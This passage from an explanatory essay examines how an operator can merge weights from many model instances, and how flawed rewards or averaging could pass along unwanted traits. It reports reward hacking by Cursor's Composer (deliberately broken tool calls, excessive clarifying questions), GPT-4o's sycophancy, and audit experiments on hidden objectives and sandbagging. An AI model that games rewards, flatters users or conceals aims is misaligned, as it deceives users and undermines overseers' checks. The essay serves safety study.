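Instances of one master start with every unit in the same place, and further training usually changes the weights too little to alter the units' roles. Such models also tend to lie in one basin of the loss, a measure of how badly a model does on a set of tasks. The loss then stays low all along the straight line between two models. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse the average of two models can be:

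loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The distance between the two sets of weights is ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance cuts the limit on the loss added by averaging to a quarter. An operator therefore has a reason to merge often, before its instances have moved far from the master.

Researchers still cannot fully explain why large language models merge as well as they do. A low loss shows only that the averaged model does well on the tasks the operator measured, and may be weak evidence about its goals. With distillation, an operator can defend against hidden traits by training a student with a different base, but simple merging rules this out.

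### When instances change a weight in opposite directions

Two instances may need opposite changes to the same weight. Song and Zheng mention that merging a model trained to write concise summaries with one trained to elaborate often makes both skills worse.

TIES-Merging is meant to resolve such conflicts in three steps. It discards small changes, takes a vote on whether each weight should rise or fall, and averages only the changes that agree with the result. Suppose five instances change a weight by 0.30, 0.20, −0.25, 0.01 and −0.02. The plain average is 0.048. TIES drops the last two changes as too small, the vote is two to one for a rise, and the average of 0.30 and 0.20 is 0.25. The candidate's change is about five times as large as the plain average, but it leaves out the decrease that one instance needed.

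If only one instance in a thousand made more than a trivial change to some weight, TIES has nothing to average that change with and keeps it at full strength. This could preserve a rare skill or a rare goal. In practice, other instances would probably have changed many of the same weights for unrelated reasons, so the rare change would be weakened or outvoted there.

It is also doubtful whether opposite weight changes are the main cause of failed merges. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 study by Cao and colleagues in which some combinations of specialised models failed badly with every merging method tested. Conflicting directions of weight change hardly predicted these failures, but differences in the models' internal activations did. Another comparison tested six merging methods on four language models. Only simple addition of task vectors reliably improved performance, and newer methods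 often made it much worse.

### One round of federated averaging

An operator can merge once, after instances have finished their work, or make averaging part of training and repeat it in rounds. McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging in 2017 for devices and institutions that want to train a model together without sending their data to a central server. After each round, the server computes

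new θ = (n₁/n)θ₁ + (n₂/n)θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)θ_K

K is the number of copies, nₖ is the number of training examples that copy k used, and n is the total across all copies. Because the shares nₖ/n add up to one, this average equals the old master plus the sum of the copies' task vectors, each scaled by λₖ = nₖ/n.

A round begins when the server sends the current master weights to an airline, a bank and a clinic. Each customer's instance trains on local records. The airline has 100 records, the bank 300 and the clinic 600. One weight starts at 0.50 in all three instances. Training raises it to 0.60 at the airline, leaves it at 0.50 at the bank and lowers it to 0.45 at the clinic. The instances send their new weights to the server but keep their records. The server averages the three values in proportion to the number of records, so the new weight is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.48. It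 does the same for every other weight. An ordinary federated system then sends out the result and starts the next round, but in a reviewed channel the result is only a candidate until it passes the gate.

The clinic's instance counts six times as much in the average as the airline's because it has more records. An instance that gets more work because its customers enjoy being flattered will also have a larger share in the average, which is the covariance that selection requires. The instances' data may also differ so much that some copies leave the common basin during local training. Song and Zheng consider this a particular problem for federated systems, since customers' records are rarely alike.

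### A thousandth of a lesson

Suppose 1,000 instances contribute equally, and only the airline's instance has learned to compare time zones when tests fail at night. The new master receives only a thousandth of that instance's task vector, the weight change that produced the skill. The same reduction applies if a single instance has acquired an unwanted goal.

Fleeming Jenkin, a Scottish engineer, raised the same problem in an 1867 review of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Many people then assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents, and Darwin's own theory of heredity also implied this. Jenkin pointed out that blending would destroy a rare advantage before natural selection could act on it. An animal with such an advantage would almost certainly mate with an ordinary partner, so its offspring would have half the advantage and its grandchildren a quarter. After ten generations,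 1/1,024 would remain. Averaging the weights of 1,000 instances dilutes a change found in only one of them by about as much in a single step.

Jenkin's objection failed because organisms do not inherit by blending. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that parents pass on separate hereditary units, which can be hidden in one generation and reappear intact in a later one. But a server that averages weights does blend them, so his argument applies there. This is partly good news for an operator worried about selected goals, because a goal that arises in one instance fades along with everything else peculiar to that instance.

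A written lesson is more like one of Mendel's units, because it can be passed on whole. A reviewer can take the time-zone lesson from one instance's list and distil it into the master, and the other 999 lists do not weaken it. An operator could therefore average weights to pass on what many instances have learned and use reviewed text for rare discoveries, although rare skills that nobody can write down would still be lost.

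Repeated rounds of averaging transfer common lessons to the master much faster than rare ones. Suppose that in every round some instances learn a skill completely, while the others keep the master's current weights. If 300 of 1,000 instances learn it each time, the master will have about two thirds of the change after three rounds. If only one instance learns it each time, the master will have about 5% after fifty rounds. The same calculation applies to an unwanted goal that keeps arising in one instance out of a thousand.

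These figures describe weights, and behavior may not change in proportion. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended two versions of the same model, one from before its developers trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, and one from after. They scored the blends on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model produces toxic text, in which higher scores are safer. For Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, the results were:

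| Share of the later version in the blend | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 43.3 |
| 70% | 54.6 |
| 90% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 86.4 |

At half strength, the later training had almost no effect on this score. Moving the weights just a tenth of the way back toward the earlier version removed about 65% of the improvement. A useful lesson that reaches the master at half strength might also do nothing. The results are less informative about a goal variant with a share of one in a thousand, because Hu and colleagues tried no share smaller than a tenth, and their two versions were separated by far more training than an instance would usually do at work.

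There is also some direct evidence that averaging can remove unwanted behavior. Song and Zheng cite Arora and colleagues (2024), who averaged models containing backdoors with other models and eliminated the backdoors without knowing what triggered them.

### Restoring a rare lesson to full strength

An operator might try to avoid dilution by adding up the task vectors without dividing by their number. The airline's lesson would then arrive at full strength, but any change that all 1,000 instances share would arrive at a thousand times its strength. Hu and colleagues found that even doubling a change can ruin a model. The model followed 75.4% of instructions in one test when they enlarged the change made by instruction training by a tenth, but only 10.3% when they doubled it. Its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

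The operator could subtract the average task vector from the airline instance's vector and add only the remainder. This would avoid multiplying what all the instances share. But the remainder contains everything unusual about the instance, including random effects of its training, the airline's coding style and perhaps an unusual aim.

A simpler remedy is to give more weight to instances that have learned something useful. If the airline's instance gets half the total weight, the master receives half of its lesson and half of everything else it learned. The operator also has to decide which instances deserve extra weight, and if it bases that decision on task scores, it reintroduces selection.

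Developers already use a form of this selection, called a greedy soup. They start with one model and try adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if the new average does better on a set of test tasks. Song and Zheng report that on image recognition this consistently beat both a plain average and the best single model. In the airline example, however, a greedy soup scored by the number of passing tests could include the instance that deletes tests, because an average that includes it might pass more often.

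### Independent and shared changes

Plain averaging reduces changes most when they differ at random between instances. If independent deviations have a standard deviation of σ, their average over N instances has a standard deviation of σ/√N, which is about 3% of σ for 1,000 instances. A change of 0.3 that every instance shares is still 0.3 after averaging, for any N.

Most changes probably lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the deviations of any two instances. The standard deviation of the average is then

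σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 1,000 instances and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 0.32σ, no better than the average of ten independent instances. Adding another million instances would hardly reduce it, because the first term does not depend on N. Many things can make instances deviate together, such as similar customers, the same flawed score or a shared memory bank, so a large population may offer much less protection than its size suggests.

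Averaging can still help if the models have learned different errors. Song and Zheng describe work on reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Averaging the weights of independently trained reward models made it harder for the model they scored to get high scores without doing what its developers wanted. One would expect this if each reward model had its own weaknesses, but averaging would not remove a weakness that all of them had learned from the same faulty ratings.

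### Medians and limits on size

A single instance can still distort a plain average if it has changed enough. Suppose the proposed change to a weight is 0.10 from each of eight instances and 2.0 from a ninth. The mean is 0.31, about three times the change proposed from each of the eight. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 0.10.

Robust aggregation methods reduce the influence of extreme updates. A server can take the median for each weight, discard the highest and lowest values before averaging, or shrink any update above a set size. These methods work best when faulty updates are a minority and the others roughly agree. If five of the nine instances drift to 0.5, the median becomes 0.5.

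| Method | Eight at 0.10, one at 2.0 | Four at 0.10, five at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest values | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Mean after limiting each value to 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

In the second case, the median does worse than the mean because it gives no weight to the four instances that have not drifted. Limiting the size of updates does best, but only because the chosen limit happens to be below the drift. If five instances had drifted to 0.25, the limit would have had no effect.

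Robust aggregation was designed mainly for systems in which a few participants are broken or dishonest. Among a master's instances, the dishonest ones may be the majority. If most instances do sales work and become more manipulative, a median treats the honest ones as outliers.

A median also removes rare lessons more completely than an average does. With 1,000 instances, a median can discard whatever fewer than half of them have learned, while an average would keep a thousandth of each instance's update. The update of 2.0 might come from an instance with an unwanted goal or from the only instance that has solved the time-zone problem, and the numbers don't show which. An operator who sees such an outlier could run that instance on test tasks before deciding whether to exclude it.

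### Updates that the operator cannot see

Investigating an outlier requires access to its update. Many federated systems block that access because an update can reveal something about the data behind it, such as a clinic's patient records. Secure aggregation lets the server recover only the sum of the updates.

One way to do this is for each pair of instances to agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three instances have updates of 0.10, 0.10 and 2.0. The first and second share the number 5, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 7.

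- The first sends 0.10 + 5 + 3 = 8.10.
- The second sends 0.10 − 5 + 7 = 2.10.
- The third sends 2.0 − 3 − 7 = −8.0.

The server adds these and gets 2.20, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. It can calculate the mean but not the median, and it cannot detect that one update was twenty times as large as the others.

Most of what a reviewer would want to do requires a separate update from each instance. Without separate updates, the operator cannot test a suspicious instance's weights, leave out everything from an instance known to delete tests, or log what each instance contributed. If the operator keeps separate task vectors on file, it can remove a bad contribution from a candidate master by repeating the arithmetic without it, which takes no new training. This repair is complete only before release, because once new instances have started from the faulty master, their own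 changes build on it.

As a compromise, the server could see the total for each small group of instances and take the median across groups. With groups of ten, nobody could read a single customer's update, and one extreme instance would affect only its own group. But the method would tolerate far fewer faulty instances. If 7% of instances are faulty and spread at random, about 52% of groups will contain at least one, so the median may be affected.

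An operator that runs all its instances on its own machines already has their weights and does not need secure aggregation. If customers train instances on their own premises and will not share the results, the operator must either lose what those instances learn or accept changes that it can review only in combination.

### Does safety training survive a merge?

Early work on merging mostly measured skills. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues also examined safety. According to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods could produce a badly misaligned model, and that a single misaligned specialist could dominate the result while scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. This is consistent with the calculation for 1,000 instances, because developers usually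 merge only a few models, so each has a large share. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed using artificial safety examples to help choose the λ values, a method that Roy and colleagues call MergeAlign.

Roy and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including their own, AlignMerge. They merged a general model, a version with extra safety training and specialised models, all from the same family. The results for LLaMA-3 8B, a model from Meta, were:

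| Model or merging method | Toxicity rate | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| First specialist | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Second specialist | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| TIES-Merging | 17.6% | 78.2 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |

The plain average kept most of the specialists' reasoning ability but lost most of the benefit of safety training. Its toxicity rate was higher than the four original models' average of 18.6%, so averaging the weights did not dilute the bad behavior in proportion. A gate that tested only reasoning would probably have accepted the averaged model.

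The lower rows show that safety training can largely survive if the merging method protects it. SafeMerge does this one layer at a time. It compares the direction of a specialist's changes with that of the safety-trained model's changes, and uses the safety-trained model's layer where they differ too much. Song and Zheng also describe researchers using task vectors to restore safety that a model had lost during further training.

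AlignMerge first uses prompts about safe and unsafe behavior to find the directions in which small weight changes affect safety most. It then looks for a candidate that is close to the specialists but moves little in those directions. In a simplified version with one direction, let t be the specialists' average change, d the candidate's change and p the strength of the penalty. The method minimises

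(d − t)² + p × d²

The best choice is d = t/(1 + p), where d is the candidate's change in a given direction, t is the specialists' change, and p is the strength of the penalty. With p = 4, the candidate makes only a fifth of the specialists' change in a direction that affects safety. In other directions p is zero, and the candidate makes the whole change. A second penalty applies if an overall alignment score falls below a minimum, such as 95% of the general model's score. Both penalties seem to matter, since the toxicity rate rose from 8.3% to 14.7% without the first and to 13.9% without the second.

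These results come from the method's inventors and rely heavily on one alignment score, which measures how clearly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe text. The method can also give more weight to specialists that score well. This is another form of selection, and it would favor any model that scored well for the wrong reasons.

The blends that Hu and colleagues made show that a model can become less safe even as its score on a test of ability rises. When they gave the earlier version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, a 10% share, accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 43.1% to 45.0%, but the safety score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, below the earlier version's own score of 60.3. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than the earlier version, but by this measure all nine of their Qwen blends scored lower than both models they came from. The differences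 from the earlier version are at most 2.5 points and could be due to chance.

Song and Zheng also warn that merged models can behave unsafely in ways that none of the original models did. Approving each instance separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the merged candidate is safe, so it needs its own tests.

Roy and colleagues point out that small losses can add up when an operator merges repeatedly, as in federated averaging. They suggest measuring how far each new merge has moved from the original aligned model in the safety directions, and rejecting any merge that exceeds a set limit. Because the reference model stays fixed, this would eventually catch steady shared drift in those directions. But the directions depend on the prompts used to find them. If those prompts are mostly about toxic language, a growing habit of deleting tests could change the weights in directions the method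 does not restrict.

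## What happened when companies fed live use back into their models?

Some companies have already used reinforcement learning, another method of transfer, to update their models from live use. Instances work for users, software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training makes each recorded action more or less likely in the next version, depending on its reward. Nobody has to write down lessons or average weights, but the next version will do more of whatever was rewarded, whether or not the company wanted it.

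### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, began with a model called Tab. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

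0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward, J:

∇J(θ) = E [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action. A positive reward makes an action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero reward has no direct effect.

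The average E in the formula covers actions chosen by the current weights, so records from an older version fit it less well. Cursor therefore released each new version of Tab quickly and trained the next one on users' reactions to it. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored far fewer bad ones.

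### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. It announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle with all the stages of a reviewed channel. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a candidate. It runs the candidate through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the candidate to users.

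The whole cycle takes about five hours, so fifty updates would take less than eleven days, although each would probably change the model less than a weekly update would. Jackson and colleagues describe the check as a way to catch candidates that are worse than the previous version. They don't mention also comparing candidates with a fixed reference.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Agent edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The rise in persistent edits is also hard to interpret without the total number of edits. If the figure measures the share of edits that persist, a model could raise it by attempting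 only easy edits, and Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky ones.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer, both of which depended on how avoiding work affected the model's reward.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received a negative reward if it tried a hard task and failed, but no penalty if it made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

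The formula for Tab suggests how this could happen. Suppose that on some hard task the model makes a proper attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Each proper attempt that fails makes further proper attempts less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. The discarded examples never enter the calculation, so nothing reverses the increase. This process would work without any intention on the model's part, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke its calls deliberately.

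Cursor corrected the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how anyone noticed it.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower the reward, but it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The habit looked reasonable at first because Cursor wanted Composer to ask when instructions were ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but a good suggestion scores higher than zero, so Tab has a reason to keep making suggestions. Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward, which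 stabilised the rate.

Jackson and colleagues chart Composer's editing rate over time, but they don't say how many released versions had either habit, how many users encountered them, or whether the evaluation suites ever flagged them. Nor do they say whether Cursor went back to an earlier version or let further training remove the habits. Each update learns from the version already in use, so any habit that grew over several updates must have passed the gate while it was still weak. If Cursor took a week to notice a habit, it could have released more than thirty versions by then.

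### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, whereas a model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve training.

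Cursor's experience with simulated tasks gives this argument some support. For some of Composer 2.5's training, Cursor removed features from working software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them, using the software's own tests to check the results. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports Cursor's warning that this led to more reward hacking, which the company found with automated monitoring tools. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then use tricks it has learned for simulations. Training on real work avoids the difference between simulated and real environments.

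However, the argument assumes that a user's objection affects the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both of their examples, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. A user annoyed by a broken tool call could not have corrected the model through the reward, because Cursor was discarding those examples. In the other example, staff caught the excess of questions through monitoring that was separate from the reward.

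Users also can't object to something they haven't noticed. Suppose Composer repaired the airline's booking software by deleting the failing tests. With no tests failing, the programmer would have no reason to complain, and the deletion would stay in the code, so the repair would do well on both user measures in Cursor's A/B test. The fault might surface months later, but Cursor typically received feedback on an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result. That should help with visible failures, but the user will also have seen less of how the model produced the result.

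Some behavior does harm because users like it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama model on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which responses would. They then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

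| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were still talking. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users still gave the most heavily trained version more hearts than the others, so by that measure alone it would have looked like a clear success. The gain was 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

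Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted Love score to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual reactions, but none of those versions had been trained on it directly. A version trained on it would easily pass such a check, even with the added goodbyes. They recommend combining the score with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, which would have shown the loss in this experiment.

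*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more serious harms in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used automatic classifiers to find conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgments, or have them act against their own values. Severe potential for these harms was rare. For example, fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

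The ratings differed according to whether users recognised the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs from Claude. They gave well below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then feeling that the words weren't theirs. This supports Cursor's argument when users discover the harm during the conversation, but is evidence against it when they don't. The study only observed ratings that people chose to give, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

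Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit harmful deference and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices did not much change the rate of harmfully deferential answers. Feedback passed through a carefully trained preference model may therefore be safer than raw ratings, though in this test the model did little to reduce harmful deference.

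### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on raw user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much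 attention to short-term feedback.

The candidate went through a much fuller review than a five-hour cycle would allow. It generally did well on automatic tests of ability and behavior, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI chose the positive measurements over the testers' impressions and released the model because users had responded well.

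The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and internal signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

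Real users helped expose the fault within days, as Cursor's argument would predict. But users' ratings had also helped produce it, and a smaller group's reactions had persuaded OpenAI to approve the model. Part of the problem was that the gate and the reward relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn better ratings was likely to do well in them.

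Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavior problems block a release, even if they were identified from testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. Training did not optimise for those impressions, so they give reviewers separate evidence, but relying on them will sometimes mean holding back a model because it seems wrong to a few people.

### How goblins outlived their reward

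OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a newer case, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The cause was a reward for Nerdy, a personality users could select, and the habit outlasted that personality. The reward came from OpenAI's own training, not from users' reactions, but the case shows what can happen when a company reuses its models' outputs.

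ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread beyond the personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them.

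OpenAI had used some of its models' outputs as training examples, and many examples in GPT-5.5's data mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had the setting, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to instruct it not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool.

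Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but OpenAI still took months to find out why they had become more frequent, partly because the first increase didn't seem alarming. A gradual rise in deference to users would be harder to detect because no single word would reveal it.

### Selection without a lasting goal

In Price equation terms, each of these rewards made some unwanted behavior contribute more to the next version. A gate could have stopped the change only by measuring something the reward missed. Meta's helpfulness score was such a measure for the farewells, as was Cursor's record of editing rates for the questions. OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy, and the closest substitute was its testers' unease.

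None of the companies reports how common its unwanted habit would have become if training had continued. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from experiments in clinical counseling and creative writing. When the researchers trained a model on a preference model's scores alone, those scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The habits the preference model favored spread to most responses and to the trained model's written reasoning, which the preference model did not explicitly score. The researchers then had a language model read training outputs at intervals and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to favor. The penalties suppressed the habits and kept training useful for longer. This method resembles an automatic version of Cursor's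 bug reports, but it depends on the language model recognizing a habit as bad.

These cases are evidence that flawed rewards can select behavior even with a working gate, but not that the models acquired lasting hidden goals. OpenAI researchers give the example of a model that comes to believe its grader prefers one way of writing loops and starts writing them that way. The model might want to satisfy the grader, but it might also have inferred that users prefer that style, or the training might have brought the style to mind. Composer's broken calls are similarly ambiguous.

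The corrections fit the simpler explanation. Cursor changed a reward and the editing rate stabilised, whereas a model trying to influence its successors might have looked for another way to do so. But even a new hack after every correction would not prove such an aim, because ordinary training could also produce new hacks. Baldo and colleagues found that their penalties still helped after they retrained the preference model on the habits already discovered, which suggests that the retrained model had other flaws for ordinary training to exploit.

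## What can a review of a candidate master detect?

OpenAI approved a sycophantic update partly because none of its required tests measured sycophancy. A reviewer can reject a candidate master only for problems that some check reveals. The available checks examine the records behind the candidate, the lessons drawn from those records, and the candidate's behavior, internals and first real work.

### Where the data came from

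Before training starts, a reviewer can check a log of which instance wrote each record, which master version and notes it was running with, and why the operator kept the record. In the earlier example of four coding instances, the instance that deleted tests most often wrote half the records. The log wouldn't mark it as faulty, since it also had the most passing tests, but it would show the instance's large share of the records, which would give a reviewer a reason to read its work. If all four instances had drifted together, their contributions would look ordinary.

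The log is also useful after something goes wrong. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes requiring detailed logs of what a model learned after release, so that people can later work out how its behavior changed. The proposal concerns models whose weights change continuously as they serve users, but it should be easier to follow in a reviewed channel, where learning reaches the master in batches. However, the instances must not be able to edit the log. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would prevent tampering and accidental edits.

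Software can screen the records themselves. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing its automatic monitoring of training data on known faults. The monitoring caught every dataset from earlier research on emergent misalignment. It also caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to have raised a severe alarm. It missed some cases where a model did only the graded part of a task, which can look like efficient work. Nobody can calculate a similar percentage for faults that researchers haven't thought of, and subliminal learning shows that some traits leave nothing in the text to detect.

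### Reading the lessons

If the channel carries written lessons, a reviewer can delete the bad ones before they reach the weights. After that, repair is no longer simple, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

Some lessons are bad only in their effects. For example, "Customers dislike long accounts of what could go wrong" may be true, but a model that learns it may stop mentioning risks. Reading the lesson can't show the reviewer whether this will happen, so the reviewer has to try it out on the approved master.

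Reviewers may also trust the author of a lesson too much. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI that applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to AI companies. When an agent submits code for review, it attaches its own account of what it did and why, and even sharp reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. A lesson is almost entirely such an account. It would probably help if one reviewer read the original record and wrote down what the instance had learned before reading the instance's own version.

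### Three thousand tests without a failure

Once the candidate exists, reviewers can give it tasks and count its failures. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent tests without deleting a test or doing anything else they object to. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a candidate passes all 3,000, reviewers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million runs. In general, n clean tests rule out rates above about 3/n, so reviewers would need about three million clean tests to rule out more than one failure in a million.

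Even this depends on the tests being independent and resembling the candidate's future work. If reviewers produced the 3,000 tests by rewording 100 situations 30 times each, the result might be little more informative than 100 tests, which would not rule out a failure rate of 3%. Habits with rare triggers are harder to detect. If a habit appears only in a type of task that makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none of that type.

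Reviewers can improve on random sampling when they know which behaviour they are looking for. If they are worried about test deletion, 3,000 difficult repairs would reveal far more than 3,000 ordinary requests. The review tests also need to last as long as the work does, because an instance that deletes tests only after its fifth failed repair would pass any review test that ended after the first. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 that criticises single-prompt tests and refusal rates because they may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

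### Looking for an unknown aim

These tests require a list of faults to test for. In an alignment audit, investigators examine a model to find out whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers measure how well audits work by building models with hidden faults and giving them to investigators who don't know what the faults are.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from the reward models used in training, even where those scores were mistaken, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Reviewers of a candidate master would have the same access as the successful teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that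 teams in another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, needed more than prompts to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

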